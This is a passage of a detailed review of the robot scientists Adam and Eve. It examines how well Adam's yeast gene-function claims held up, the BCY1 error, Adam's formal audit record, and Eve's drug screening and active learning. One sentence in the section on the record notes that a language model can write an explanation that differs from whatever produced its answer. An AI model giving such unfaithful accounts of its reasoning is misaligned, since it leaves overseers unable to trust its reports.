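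King responds that programmers should not get all the credit for what their machines discover, just as teachers do not get all the credit for their pupils' discoveries, an analogy he borrows from the computer scientist Alan Turing. The analogy is fair, but it does not establish how much of the work the programmers did.

Lovelace's objection is strong against Adam's hypotheses but much weaker against its experimental results. The builders' method was already routine and largely fixed the list of candidate genes, since anyone who ran the same search on the same databases would have obtained the same list. The experiments, however, added information that the builders did not have. No database recorded how yeast without YER152C would respond to 2-aminoadipate, and two of the 20 predictions failed to reach significance, which could not have happened if the set-up had guaranteed the outcome.

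The physicists Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate, and Elihu Abrahams objected on other grounds in a letter to *Science* in June 2009. They used the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, which works within accepted ideas, and revolutionary science, which replaces them. Communications of the ACM quotes them as writing that even if machines contributed to normal science, "we see no mechanism by which they could create a Kuhnian revolution".

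Adam's builders replied that August in *Make way for robot scientists* (Byrne, Liakata and colleagues, 2009). They agreed that nobody could yet automate revolutionary science and again described Adam's findings as modest but not trivial. They rejected the idea that normal science adds little to knowledge, since that would dismiss most of science. They also argued that scientific ability, like skill at chess, lies on a continuum, and that machines might move up it gradually, as chess computers had. Chess is an imperfect comparison because its rules and pieces are fixed, and King later wrote that science would be harder to automate because experiments take place in the physical world. But the critics had said only that they could not see how a machine would bring about a scientific revolution, and had not shown that it was impossible.

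The exchange was about what machines might eventually achieve, and it has little bearing on whether Adam's 12 claims were true or new. King later told Communications of the ACM that Adam knew more facts than any human but lacked "a deep understanding of biology", which he thought scientists need to handle concepts in new ways. Adam's claims did not require that understanding, because each only matched a gene to an enzyme.

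## After 2009: what independent checks of Adam's claims found

In April 2009 King's group said that separate manual experiments had confirmed that Adam's hypotheses were new and correct. Those experiments covered one enzyme and three genes. The claim about one of the genes, YGL202W, was already in the literature, so only two of the 12 new claims, about YJL060W and YER152C, were supported by a direct assay. The other ten rested on Adam's growth measurements and a search of databases and papers for contradictory evidence.

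The group that built Adam picked the genes to assay, ran the assays and read the literature, so these checks were independent of Adam but not of its builders. The group published the error it found, which counts in its favour. Outside evidence on the 12 claims comes mainly from public gene databases, which biologists have kept updating since.

### Purified proteins

Adam had linked all three genes to 2-aminoadipate transaminase, the lysine enzyme. To test this directly, the group had cells make each gene's protein with a chemical tag attached, then used the tag to purify the protein. Aberystwyth University's *Protein expression* describes the next step, in which the researchers mixed the protein with 2-aminoadipate and added 2-oxoglutarate to start the reaction. A working transaminase produces glutamate from these compounds. Another enzyme in the mixture breaks down the glutamate and makes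 NADPH, which absorbs ultraviolet light, so the absorbance rises faster when the transaminase is more active.

All three proteins showed activity. The group ran the same test with no protein and with the protein from a fourth gene, YDL168W, purified in the same way. If a contaminant from the purification had caused the signal, the fourth protein should have produced it too.

This was a sensible negative control but not a very demanding one, because YDL168W encodes an alcohol dehydrogenase, a different kind of enzyme. Transaminases often accept several similar molecules, so a harder test would have been another yeast transaminase with a different job in the cell, which might also have passed. The group partly addressed this by reporting more activity with 2-aminoadipate than with two other amino acids, alanine and aspartate.

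The assay also ran the reaction in reverse from the way yeast makes lysine. Aberystwyth University's *Summary of Evidence About the Genes Encoding the Orphan Enzyme 2A2OA* cites work from 1969 showing that one natural form of the enzyme performs poorly in that direction. A positive reading still shows that the protein can catalyse the reaction, but it gives little information about how much the living cell depends on that protein.

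One of Adam's new claims linked YDL168W to an enzyme that acts on the amino acid threonine. The group had the purified protein but published no test of this claim.

### Strains without two genes

The group also built strains that lacked two of the three genes. If two genes share a job, removing both should do more harm than removing either one.

Aberystwyth University reports that removing YGL202W and YJL060W together killed the yeast. It also reports that the strain lacking both YGL202W and YER152C responded more strongly to added nutrients than either single-deletion strain, and that the strain lacking both YJL060W and YER152C behaved much like the strain lacking YJL060W alone.

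All of these results are consistent with Adam's conclusions, as the university says, but some support them much more than others. The stronger response is evidence for YER152C, since it suggests that this gene matters more once YGL202W is gone. The pair that showed no extra effect is harder to use as evidence. Perhaps YGL202W was making up for the loss of both genes, but under that explanation Adam's claim would have survived whether or not the researchers saw an effect.

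The lethal double deletion is the most dramatic result, but it is ambiguous. A strain that has lost only the ability to make lysine should survive when lysine is added to the dish, just as the 2004 strains survived when they received the right amino acid. If the double deletion is fatal even with lysine present, the two genes must share another function. The university's account does not name the growth medium, so the deaths show that the two genes overlap in function, but not that they do so at this step.

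The enzyme's weight offered another check. The 1969 study had found two forms in yeast, one weighing about 100 kilodaltons (a unit of molecular mass) and the other about 140. The protein from YJL060W weighs about 50 and is known to form pairs, so it fits the lighter form. YER152C's protein weighs nearly the same and would fit too if it also forms pairs. YGL202W had the best growth results, but its protein weighs about 56, so a pair would weigh 112, well short of 140. Aberystwyth University lists this mismatch as evidence against the assignment and suggests that a measurement error or a later change to the protein could explain it. The university still judged the overall evidence "generally weakest for YER152C" and concluded that this gene "probably" encodes the enzyme.

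### Six discoveries that were already known

The literature search was the only check that covered all 20 genes. It found good evidence that six of Adam's hypotheses were already established. Adam's database, mostly taken from KEGG and frozen in October 2006, lacked the relevant entries, and the software could not distinguish a missing record from a gap in human knowledge.

The search was fairly light. Under Aberystwyth University's protocol, the researcher looks up each gene in three databases, and reading the literature is optional. The university's notes on one gene, *YHR163W (SOL3)* (2008), consist of three short database entries and one paper. That is enough to catch a well-known function but could miss an obscure result in an old biochemistry journal, so "new" here means that nobody found the claim in the obvious places.

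Databases can also err in the other direction. Before 2008, the Saccharomyces Genome Database (SGD), the main public reference on yeast genes, listed YJL060W as encoding a quite different enzyme, an arylformamidase. The group traced this listing to a paper that had left open whether the gene encoded that enzyme.

The six known genes served as positive controls. They were unusually trustworthy because nobody had planned them as controls, so nobody could have tuned Adam to pass them. Adam's growth tests supported five of the six and missed MEU1. That is a detection rate of 83%, but with only six cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

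Positive controls measure how often a system detects true links, but not how often it accepts false ones, which matters more to someone deciding whether to believe the 12 new claims. To measure that, the group would have needed to include gene-enzyme pairings they knew to be wrong. They unintentionally tested one pairing that, according to the literature, was probably wrong, involving the gene BCY1, and Adam accepted it.

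Published studies contain enough evidence to judge seven of the 20 hypotheses. Six were right and one was probably wrong. Adam's experiments supported five of the six right ones, but also the one that was probably wrong. Seven cases are far too few to conclude that the growth tests could not separate true hypotheses from false ones, but they provide no evidence that the tests could. They also suggest that much of Adam's success came from the sequence search, since most of these hypotheses were already right when the search produced them. The proportion that were right is a little inflated, because papers report what a gene does far more often than what it doesn't do.

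### The BCY1 mistake

Adam hypothesized that BCY1 encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that splits glutamine into glutamate and ammonia. The growth evidence was among the strongest for any of the 20 genes. All 11 nutrients had an effect, and the published probability was below 0.0001.

The researchers found the problem by looking the gene up. Aberystwyth University's *YIL033C (BCY1)* (2008), a page of notes from that May, records that biologists already knew BCY1 as part of protein kinase A. A kinase changes the behaviour of other proteins by attaching phosphate to them, and this one influences metabolism, cell division and the response to stress. BCY1's protein keeps the kinase switched off until a signalling molecule, cyclic AMP, arrives. Without BCY1, the cell can't keep the kinase switched off in this way, and its response to many nutrients may change. By 2008, KEGG, the source of most of Adam's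 database, also included this description.

Adam could not propose this explanation because its model left out kinases and every other form of control. When a strain grew oddly, the software could only propose a missing enzyme as the cause.

The claim may still be correct. Aberystwyth University points out that the protein could be both a regulator and a glutaminase, and calls it "intriguing" that BCY1 mutants are sensitive to a shortage of ammonium, which glutaminase would help supply. A direct assay for glutaminase could have settled the question, but the group published none. SGD's *BCY1 / YIL033C Overview* now describes only the kinase role.

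### Why a small probability did not help

A tiny probability in Adam's test is good evidence that the two strains respond differently, but both explanations of BCY1 predict exactly that.

Write G for a missing glutaminase, R for disturbed regulation and D for the growth data. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two explanations as

P(G given D) / P(R given D) = [P(D given G) / P(D given R)] × [P(G) / P(R)]

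This formula does not include the hypothesis that the strains do not differ. Suppose the data had a 50% chance under G, a 50% chance under R and a 0.01% chance if the strains were the same. If someone considers only G and "no difference", and starts with them equally likely, G ends up with a probability of 99.98%. If they also consider R, and start with all three equally likely, G ends up at about 50%. Ten more plates of the same experiment would make "no difference" even less likely but would not change the odds between G and R. Biologists already had good evidence of BCY1's regulatory role, so R should have started out much more probable than G.

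King's later advice, to check how well a hypothesis predicts the data in absolute terms, would not have cast doubt on the glutaminase hypothesis either, because it predicted 11 effects and Adam observed 11. Testing a nutrient unrelated to glutaminase could have separated the explanations. A strain that lacked only glutaminase should respond to it normally, while a strain with a disturbed kinase might not. But Adam selected nutrients because they were close to the enzyme in question, so the hypothesis predicted an effect in every test Adam ran on BCY1.

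A stricter or looser threshold would not have fixed this. Tightening it would have excluded YER152C, which the enzyme assay supported and which passed with a probability of 0.0332, well before it excluded BCY1. Loosening it enough to admit MEU1, which the literature supported but which failed with a probability of 0.1421, would also have admitted the unconfirmed claim about YJL045W, at 0.1300.

The test of MEU1 probably failed because a similar gene, PNP1, could do the same job, so deleting MEU1 alone would barely change growth. The two genes arose when a single ancestral gene was duplicated, and Adam had linked both to the same enzyme. A strain without both genes would have been a better test, but Adam worked only with single deletions.

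Adam's decision rule then made the miss worse. According to Aberystwyth University's *Procedure to automatically eliminate hypotheses based on integrated trial results*, when the combined probability exceeded 0.05, the software denied the hypothesis and marked its opposite as confirmed. Applied to MEU1, this rule confirms a false statement because the evidence for the true one was weak. Failing to detect an effect should have left the question open.

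### Whether testing several nutrients inflated the results

Adam tried up to 11 nutrients on a strain, and the published accuracy for each gene is the best score among them. This favours genes tested with more nutrients, because they had more chances to get a high score by luck.

The published probabilities are better than this. Aberystwyth University's *Procedure to calculate the strength of evidence based on integrated trials results* lists multiple testing as a concern and describes comparing a gene's combined accuracies with what chance would produce. The figures for the transaminase fit that description. YJL060W's best single results were 0.03, for two nutrients, and its published probability is lower, at 0.0084, as one would expect if two fairly good results reinforce each other. YER152C had one good result, 0.02, and two poor ones, and its published probability is higher than 0.02.

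YER152C's pass still depended on how the group combined the trials. A cruder correction works out the chance that the best of three independent tests would reach 0.02 by luck:

1 − (1 − 0.02)³ ≈ 0.059

That is just over the threshold, but 0.02 is rounded, so the result could be anywhere from 0.044 to 0.073. Adam's record nevertheless lists "confirmed", with no indication that the result was close to the threshold.

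### What became of the 12 claims

For six of the 12 genes, biologists in 2009 already had direct evidence of a different function. King's group did not count this as a contradiction unless the other function could explain the growth results, as it could for BCY1. The rule is defensible because many enzymes catalyse more than one reaction. But it depends heavily on someone's judgement about what could explain a growth curve, and the BCY1 case shows that a cell's growth can change for unexpected reasons.

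The group's arguments that the functions could coexist rest mostly on plausibility. YDL168W's enzyme acts on alcohols, and threonine contains the same chemical group as an alcohol. A human gene is known to combine the two functions attributed to GTT2. For XYL2, Aberystwyth University objects that the evidence for the established function did not come from purified protein. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to Adam's claim about the same gene.

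Later database entries for five of the genes give mixed support to Adam's claims. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) keeps a public record for each gene. NCBI's *2-aminoadipate transaminase [Saccharomyces cerevisiae S288C]*, updated in 2024, gives YER152C the function that Adam proposed, and SGD-Wiki's *YER152C* has the same description. NCBI's *SOL3 6-phosphogluconolactonase SOL3 [Saccharomyces cerevisiae S288C]* and NCBI's *SOL4 6-phosphogluconolactonase SOL4 [Saccharomyces cerevisiae S288C]* conflict with Adam's claims about those two related genes. For a third member of that family, SOL1, an undated record at the Yeast Resource Center lists no molecular function. SGD's *YJL218W* describes that gene's product as a putative acetyltransferase, and Alliance of Genome Resources' *YJL218W* marks its more specific function as only a prediction.

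| Gene | Enzyme Adam proposed | Later database description |
|---|---|---|
| YER152C | 2-aminoadipate transaminase | The same enzyme |
| YJL218W | Serine O-acetyltransferase | Putative acetyltransferase, similar to bacterial enzymes that act on galactosides |
| SOL3 | Glucosamine-6-phosphate deaminase | 6-phosphogluconolactonase |
| SOL4 | Glucosamine-6-phosphate deaminase | 6-phosphogluconolactonase |
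| SOL1 | Glucosamine-6-phosphate deaminase | No known molecular function; tests ruled out 6-phosphogluconolactonase |

The results for these five genes are one match, one enzyme of the same broad type with a different predicted target, two different enzymes, and one function still unknown. For the other seven genes, the comparison stops at 2009, when YJL060W had been assayed and the remaining six had only Adam's growth evidence.

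None of the five entries reports a test that refuted Adam's claim. A database may omit a function because nobody has looked for it, and Aberystwyth University argued in 2009 that the experiments behind the SOL3 and SOL4 descriptions might not distinguish the two enzymes. Still, of the five claims, only the one with a direct assay matches the databases. That match may not be independent support, because curators compile these entries from published work and YER152C's may simply repeat the assay that King's group ran. The NCBI entry lists the enzyme activity as established but the protein's role in making anything inside the cell as "predicted".

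The three SOL claims are not really independent, either. Adam derived them from the same family resemblance, so an error about one would cast doubt on the others. The 12 claims concern only seven enzymes, and a fairly small set of further assays could have covered them all.

Biochemists still treated the transaminase question as open after 2009. In 2013, Bulfer, Brunzelle and Trievel published the three-dimensional structure of the protein from the gene YGL202W (abstract reproduced on Proteopedia). The paper's title still called the protein a "putative" version of the enzyme, four years after Adam's builders had suggested that their results might have solved a 50-year-old puzzle.

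### How a robot study tests a gene's function now

About 880 of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes still have no known function. Bjurström, Gower and colleagues, including King, studied one of them, YGR067C, in *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (2026), using the robot Eve to grow the yeast. Yeast first ferments glucose into ethanol and, when the glucose runs out, switches to consuming the ethanol by respiration. The researchers themselves came up with the hypothesis that YGR067C regulates this switch, because its protein resembles a known regulator of it.

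Adam's model could not express this type of function. The measurements were also much richer than Adam's. Eve recorded growth every 20 minutes, and the team took samples at 12 and 24 hours to measure which genes were active and which small molecules had built up. Growth can show that deleting a gene matters, and gene activity adds some idea of what the deletion disturbs.

At 12 hours, several groups of respiration genes were less active in the deletion strain than in ordinary yeast, as the hypothesis predicted. The strain also grew about 12% faster, which the researchers had not predicted. Its level of cyclic AMP, the molecule that releases the kinase held back by BCY1's protein, was almost eight times as high as in ordinary yeast. The cyclic AMP figure comes from noisy data with a lenient threshold, but a similar reading would have been a useful clue in the BCY1 case.

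The two computer models the team ran did badly. Both describe metabolism without the regulation that controls it, as Adam's model did. Neither contained YGR067C, so to imitate its loss the researchers removed five to 12 respiration reactions at random, repeated this 500 times and averaged the results. One model predicted the direction of change in gene activity correctly 2% of the time, and the other about 20%. Bjurström and colleagues conclude that the technique needs refinement and that a model that included gene regulation would fit the hypothesis better.

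The team found the original hypothesis broadly accurate but too vague, and narrowed it to say that YGR067C switches on the genes for consuming ethanol before the glucose is gone. The narrower version fits the data, but they formed it after seeing those data, so it still needs to be tested in a new experiment. They also did not measure the glucose and ethanol in the cultures, so the two strains may have been at different stages of growth when sampled, although a gene that marks the switch to ethanol had become more active in both by 24 hours.

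A deletion strain from a collection may also carry an unknown mutation in another gene, which could be changing its behaviour. Biologists normally rule this out by putting the gene back to see whether the effect disappears, or by making the deletion again in fresh yeast. Bjurström and colleagues did neither, so they call their attribution of the effects to YGR067C "provisional".

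## 2009: Adam's complete record of its own work

King's group had an unusually full record of how Adam reached its conclusion about BCY1, but they found the mistake by looking the gene up. They had written down Adam's hypotheses, experimental designs, measurements and conclusions in formal logic, which a computer can search and check. The record links 6,657,024 readings of cloudiness, which form 26,495 growth curves, to the claims that Adam tested with them. It has over 10,000 parts, nested ten levels deep, and takes up 366 megabytes. King and colleagues believed in 2011 that nobody had described a substantial scientific investigation in more detail. They regarded their journal article as a summary of the record for human readers.

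### A vocabulary for experiments

In ordinary English, "the yeast grew better" could mean that it grew faster, started growing earlier or reached a higher density. The group avoided this kind of ambiguity with an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a subject, their definitions and the possible relations between them. For example, an ontology of experiments can specify that a trial has tests as parts, and that an observation is different from the conclusion someone draws from it.

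Larisa Soldatova and King had already built EXPO, an ontology of about 200 classes meant to cover experiments in any science. *An ontology for a Robot Scientist* (Soldatova, Clare and colleagues, 2006) extended it to the equipment of a robot laboratory, down to the shape of the wells in a plate. The version for Adam's investigations was called LABORS, the Laboratory Ontology for Robot Scientists.

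The measurements went into an ordinary database. From the database and LABORS, the group generated files in Datalog, a language of facts and rules that a program can reason with. A typical statement is

encodes(yer152c, ec_2_6_1_39)

which means that the gene YER152C encodes an enzyme of class 2.6.1.39, the class of 2-aminoadipate transaminase.

### From the main question to one well

The supplement to Adam's results shows a path through the record for YER152C and the nutrient lysine. Each row in this table is part of the row above it.

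| Level | Kind of unit | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investigation | Whether science can be automated |
| 2 | Investigation | Whether Adam can discover something new |
| 3 | Study | Which genes encode the orphan enzymes |
| 4 | Study | Which genes encode 2-aminoadipate transaminase |
| 5 | Cycle of studies | Work on YER152C |
| 6 | Study | Whether YER152C encodes the enzyme |
| 7 | Cycle | The first round of testing, and the only one |
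| 8 | Trial | Whether lysine affects the deletion strain and ordinary yeast differently |
| 9 | Test | One of the four combinations of strain and medium |
| 10 | Replicate | One well, with 298 readings from the experiment and 51 from the earlier growth in rich medium |

Between levels 6 and 8, the claim changes from one about a gene to one about growth. Soldatova and Rzhetsky (2011), in *Representation of research hypotheses*, explain that Adam could physically handle only yeast strains and nutrients, so its software had to turn each claim about a gene into predictions about them. For YER152C it made three predictions, one for each available nutrient. The one for lysine is

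affects_growth(C00047, delta_YER152C)

where C00047 is the database code for lysine and "delta" marks the strain without the gene.

The software also recorded the opposite of each hypothesis, because databases usually treat a missing statement as false, while ontologies treat it as unknown. Recording both versions prevented confusion when information moved between databases and ontologies.

At the bottom of the path, Aberystwyth University describes a single well of ordinary yeast. The strain came from Manchester University and grew in well A11 of plate 11448 during the preparatory stage, then in well A11 of plate 15632 during the experiment.

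### What an auditor could check

An auditor could use this record to find out which wells support a conclusion, what Adam predicted, and whether two strains grew at the same temperature and in the same medium. Every plate had a barcode, and Soldatova and colleagues designed the database to let users look up the settings of each machine that had handled a given plate.

An auditor could also check Adam's record for two common faults in published research. One is leaving out failures. Aberystwyth University lists a separate file for each of the 20 genes, including the two whose hypotheses missed the significance threshold. The other is changing the hypothesis between the introduction and the conclusion without saying so, which Soldatova and Rzhetsky say is still common. The conclusion in Adam's record refers to the original hypothesis by its label, so a program could detect a substitution.

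The YER152C record shows how useful this can be, because parts of it disagree. It marks the prediction about lysine as confirmed, but its summary of the study reports that only two of the three nutrients reached 70% accuracy, and lysine was the one that fell short. Soldatova and Rzhetsky mention a possible rule that would confirm the claim about the gene if two of the three predictions were confirmed. The claim doesn't depend on this rule, because the published probability for the gene comes from a different calculation, but an auditor would want to know which rule was used to mark the lysine prediction as confirmed.

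The same example contains several slips:

- The logical form of some negative predictions lacks the word "not", which makes them identical to the positive ones.
- A sentence in the lysine trial names a different compound, C00065.
- The well described above has the same time of peak density (23.9792) and the same signal-to-noise ratio (460.335) for both stages of growth. Two separate stages would be very unlikely to match this closely, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

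These mistakes are in a web version made for human readers and may not be in the Datalog files, but an auditor would have to compare the two versions before relying on either. The record also changed after publication. The group amended the relations between the record's parts in May 2010, and in 2011 King and colleagues counted 9,312 parts, compared with the original figure of over 10,000.

### What the record could not show

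A complete record of Adam's reasoning about BCY1 would still lead to the wrong explanation, because Adam's model left out how enzymes are controlled. The record shows which hypotheses Adam considered, but an auditor needs outside knowledge to notice one that is missing.

An earlier format might have prompted the question. The YER152C record that Soldatova and colleagues published in 2006 had entries for the model's assumptions and for alternative explanations, which were that the incubator was too cold, that the nutrient had not entered the cells, and that samples had contaminated one another. Its conclusion was also more careful, describing the growth data as "consistent with" the hypothesis. The 2009 example has only the hypothesis, its opposite and a verdict of confirmed or denied. But the 2006 list didn't include the alternative that mattered for BCY1, which is that the gene affects growth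 through some other function.

Adam's data did contain a reason to doubt the glutaminase claim. Before each experiment, Adam grew the yeast in a rich medium and recorded its growth, but it did not use these readings to test its hypotheses. King and colleagues later published them for another purpose. Of the 20 deletion strains, the one without BCY1 had a growth rate 0.205 lower than that of ordinary yeast in the rich medium, while no other strain differed by more than 0.038 in either direction. A rich medium supplies many compounds that cells otherwise have to make, so losing one metabolic enzyme often matters less there. A large slowdown therefore suggests a broader disturbance, but doesn't prove one. Someone who already suspected the claim could have found this evidence in the record, but Adam had no procedure for looking for it.

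The record was also weaker on the physical work. Caliper Life Sciences wrote the software that controlled the robots and kept its source code closed, so outsiders could not inspect how it turned a plan into movements. Soldatova and colleagues note that their plate reader did not report how hard it shook a plate. Sparkes and colleagues concede that people were better than the robot at noticing flawed plastic, faulty instruments and misplaced plates. A later paper, *End-to-End provenance representation for the understandability and reproducibility of scientific experiments*, criticizes EXPO for concentrating on how people design an experiment and not capturing the conditions in which it runs or the history of its execution. LABORS and the database filled part of that gap by recording plate histories and machine settings.

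### Who has used the record

The group argued that a formal record would make data easier to reuse, and in 2011 King and colleagues tested this on Adam's data. They searched the record for comparable growth measurements and found that 17 of the 20 deletion strains grew slightly faster than ordinary yeast in the minimal medium, and 18 did in the rich one. This was surprising because biologists often assume that evolution has already maximised the growth of ordinary yeast.

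They then compared the results with a flux-balance model, which calculates the flow through a cell's reactions that would give the fastest growth, and the model failed to predict the changes. It could not have predicted faster growth after a deletion, because it assumes that growth is already at its maximum. Some of the other mismatches are weaker evidence against the model. For each of the three transaminase genes, the published simulation shut down the whole reaction and predicted a large fall in growth. But Adam had concluded that all three genes encode the enzyme, in which case the other two could keep the reaction going.

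This reuse produced new results without new experiments, some of them from data that the original study had ignored. But the people who reused the record had also made it, and they acknowledged that one demonstration could not prove that the approach works in general. There is no clear evidence that anyone outside the team has re-analysed the files. Rzhetsky, who was at the University of Chicago, co-wrote a paper on how to represent Adam's hypotheses, but it did not re-examine the growth data.

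Difficult access may be part of the reason. Aberystwyth University's *Results* page lists King at Manchester as the contact for the supplement to the 2009 paper, but King has since moved to Cambridge and Chalmers. An outsider would also have to learn LABORS and Datalog before auditing the record.

### Why the record matched the reasoning

Soldatova and Rzhetsky describe how the parts of Adam's software passed hypotheses to one another as logical statements, which were translated into English for people. The recorded statement that lysine would affect the strain without YER152C was the same one the software used to plan the experiment, so the software's design ensured that the record matched the hypothesis Adam used. Scientists, by contrast, usually write up their reasoning afterwards and may misremember or tidy it, and a language model can write an explanation that differs from whatever produced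 its answer.

This guarantee covers the hypotheses and predictions better than the rest of the record. People decided how to describe the higher levels, such as the investigation into automating science, and the Datalog files were exported from the database. The missing "not" was probably dropped in an export of this kind, since software working from that version could not have distinguished a prediction from its opposite.

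### King's proposal for machine-made claims

In the 2026 survey, King argues that a purely neural system cannot guarantee a faithful record of how it reached a conclusion. He proposes that every scientific claim come with a machine-readable account of its evidence. Adam's example record for YER152C already contains much of what he asks for.

| What King wants in the account | What the YER152C example contains |
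|---|---|
| The hypothesis or model under assessment | The hypothesis and its opposite |
| The evidence used | Growth data from the trials |
| Deductions and simulations | Predictions for three nutrients |
| The experiments chosen, and why | The design of the trial; the rules for choosing nutrients are in separate files |
| The observations | Growth measurements for individual wells |
| The analyses applied | Comparisons of growth curves and random forest scores |
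| Changes in the system's beliefs | "Confirmed" or "denied", with no probability that the hypothesis is true |
| Human and machine contributions | Adam as the investigator; the human contributors are on another page |
| Remaining uncertainty | The best score and the share of scores at or above 70% |

King's group had to invent a vocabulary, but the builders of a new system could use later standards. King gives the examples of PROV-O, which describes who or what produced a piece of data and through which activity, and RO-Crate, which packages data, software and descriptions together.

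An account could include everything in the table and still support a mistake like the one about BCY1, because no entry covers what the model leaves out. King addresses this separately, by asking that systems recognise problems outside the area where people have validated them. A line in each of Adam's records stating that the model did not include the control of enzymes would have given readers a reason to check whether BCY1 had a regulatory role. Adam's builders could have written that line because they had built the model by hand and knew roughly what was in it. Such a line is much harder to write for a neural network, because its information is spread across millions or billions of numbers.

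## 2015 to 2022: Eve screens drugs, then tests published findings

King's group built its second robot scientist, Eve, to look for compounds that might become drugs, mainly against malaria and other tropical diseases that attract little commercial research. This work is harder to check than Adam's in one respect, because Eve's laboratory results for a compound can be correct even if the compound is useless as a medicine.

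It is also harder to credit Eve's findings to its ability to learn. Eve could screen compounds by testing all of them or by learning from its results which to test next. Its two best-known findings came from screening without this learning, and the published evidence that learning saves money came from a simulation.

### Three modes

*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes three modes of Eve that follow the early stages of drug discovery.

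In the first mode, Eve screened a library (a stored collection of compounds) by testing each compound at one concentration. A compound that passed was a "hit". Many hits are false because few compounds in a library work. If 50 compounds in a library of 14,400 are active, and the test passes all 50 but also wrongly passes 1% of the rest, about 144 of the 194 hits will be false.

Eve therefore had a mode for retesting hits. A typical plate held eight compounds, each at six concentrations including zero, with eight copies of each combination.

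The last mode was active learning. The software used the confirmed hits to build a model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure. It described each molecule by a long list of yes-or-no entries recording which short chains of linked atoms the molecule contains. It gave each entry a weight and added up the weights to get a prediction. It also estimated how uncertain each prediction was.

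Eve favoured compounds with high predicted activity and compounds with uncertain predictions. Suppose the model predicts an activity of 0.7 for one compound, give or take 0.1, and 0.5 for another, give or take 0.4. A program that adds the two numbers for each compound will test the second, which might turn out to be much better. If it always picked the highest prediction instead, it may never explore large parts of the library. Eve couldn't make new compounds, so it could choose only from those in its store.

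### Yeast in place of the parasite

The malaria drug pyrimethamine works by blocking dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that cells need to make DNA. Humans have their own version, so a good drug has to block the parasite's version and spare the human one.

Yeast needs DHFR too, which allowed the researchers to use it as a stand-in. They removed yeast's own DHFR gene and replaced it with the gene from the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* in one strain, a drug-resistant form of that gene in another, and the human gene in a third. Each strain also made a fluorescent protein of a different colour. Eve grew all three together in one well, added a compound and measured each colour every 90 minutes. The ideal compound satisfies a logical formula:

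blocks parasite DHFR AND blocks drug-resistant parasite DHFR AND NOT blocks human DHFR

If all three strains grow poorly, the compound is probably just toxic to yeast. Adam's experiments had no such check for general effects.

The researchers first tried the method on pyrimethamine, a drug known to target the enzyme DHFR. Bilsland, Pir and colleagues (2011), in *Functional Expression of Parasite Drug Targets and Their Human Orthologs in Yeast*, used it to check whether the engineered strains had the right sensitivities. Bilsland, Sparkes and colleagues (2013), in *Yeast-based automated high-throughput screens to identify anti-parasitic lead compounds*, then found that reducing the amount of DHFR a parasite strain made could make it at least 50 times more sensitive to the drug. To count as a hit, a compound had to cut the parasite strain's growth score to less than half of the human strain's,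 and the ratio of the two scores had to be well outside the normal variation on the plate.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the yeast system is "a *model* of what we really are interested in", which is whether the parasite dies and the patient's cells survive. The yeast test can't show whether the compound reaches a parasite inside a red blood cell, whether the body breaks the compound down first, or whether it harms human cells in a way unrelated to DHFR.

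The 2013 study measured part of this gap. Bilsland and colleagues took 36 compounds that were hits in tests on yeast strains carrying enzymes from *Trypanosoma brucei*, which causes sleeping sickness, or from related parasites, and tested them on living *T. brucei*. Eighteen killed the parasite and five more slowed it severely, for a total of 64%. This is encouraging, but they did not report testing a matching set of compounds that had failed the yeast test, so it is unclear how much better the hits were than other compounds from the library.

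The results also varied by target. Three of the 36 compounds had hit only an enzyme called PGK, and none of the three killed the parasite. Bilsland and colleagues suggest that *T. brucei* may not need that form of PGK at the life stage they tested. If so, the yeast tests correctly showed that the compounds hit the enzyme, but hitting it was of little use against the parasite at that stage.

*Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* warns that an autonomous platform will produce nothing useful if its test is a poor proxy for the real goal. This problem affects all drug screening, and faster screening does not solve it. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) point out that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010 despite huge technical gains, and that drugs fail in clinical development more often than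 they did in the 1970s. A learning system may be more exposed to a bad proxy than a plain screen because it looks for compounds that score well, including any that do so because of some quirk of yeast.

### TNP-470

The 2015 paper's main drug finding concerned TNP-470, a compound researchers had investigated as a cancer treatment. Eve found that it strongly inhibited yeast that depended on *P. vivax* DHFR.

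The team then used purified enzymes to measure the concentration of TNP-470 needed to halve each enzyme's activity (the IC50). It was 0.16 µM for the parasite enzyme and more than 165 µM for the human one, so the parasite enzyme was about 1,000 times more sensitive. This directly tests the claim that TNP-470 blocks parasite DHFR, and it is better evidence than most of Adam's claims received. It is still only indirect evidence that TNP-470 could treat malaria.

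TNP-470's effect on malaria parasites was also known before Eve's work. Other researchers had shown that it and related compounds slow the growth of another malaria parasite, *Plasmodium falciparum*, and reduce infection in mice, and had attributed this to a different enzyme, MetAP2. Eve's new contribution was evidence of a second target. Williams and colleagues argue that this could make resistance less likely, since a parasite would have to change both enzymes at once.

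They describe TNP-470 as a drug under investigation in one passage and as "an approved compound" in another. The difference matters because approved drugs have already passed safety trials in people, which is much of the appeal of finding new uses for old drugs.

### Which part of Eve earned the credit

TNP-470 came from a library of about 1,600 approved drugs. The researchers considered the library too small for active learning, so Eve screened all of it and then retested the hits. Without its learning software, the robot would have tested the same compounds and found the same hit.

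Eve ran its learning mode on real compounds. The researchers gave it results for 4,800 compounds from a different library of 14,400, and the software chose 96 more to test in each of three rounds. People still had to start some of the programs between steps. Williams and colleagues name no drug lead from these rounds. The rounds showed that Eve could repeat the cycle of choosing and testing compounds, but not that this worked better than ordinary screening.

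For that comparison, they used a simulation. Eve had already screened the whole library of 14,400 compounds, so the researchers could let the learning program "choose" a compound and then look up the result. This let them study thousands of cycles, far more than they could have run physically. They scored each run as

net benefit = cost saved on untested compounds − value of missed hits − cost of the learning cycles

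Whether learning which compounds to test saves money depends heavily on the prices. Suppose the program tests 5,760 compounds, 40% of the library, and skips 8,640 that would have cost $1 each to test. It misses five hits and runs ten cycles at $100 each. If a hit is worth $500, the net benefit is $8,640 − $2,500 − $1,000 = $5,140. If a hit is worth $2,000, the net result is a loss of $2,360. Williams and colleagues tried a range of prices and found that learning paid off under most of them. In their example for *P. vivax*, testing between a third and a half of the library was cheapest.

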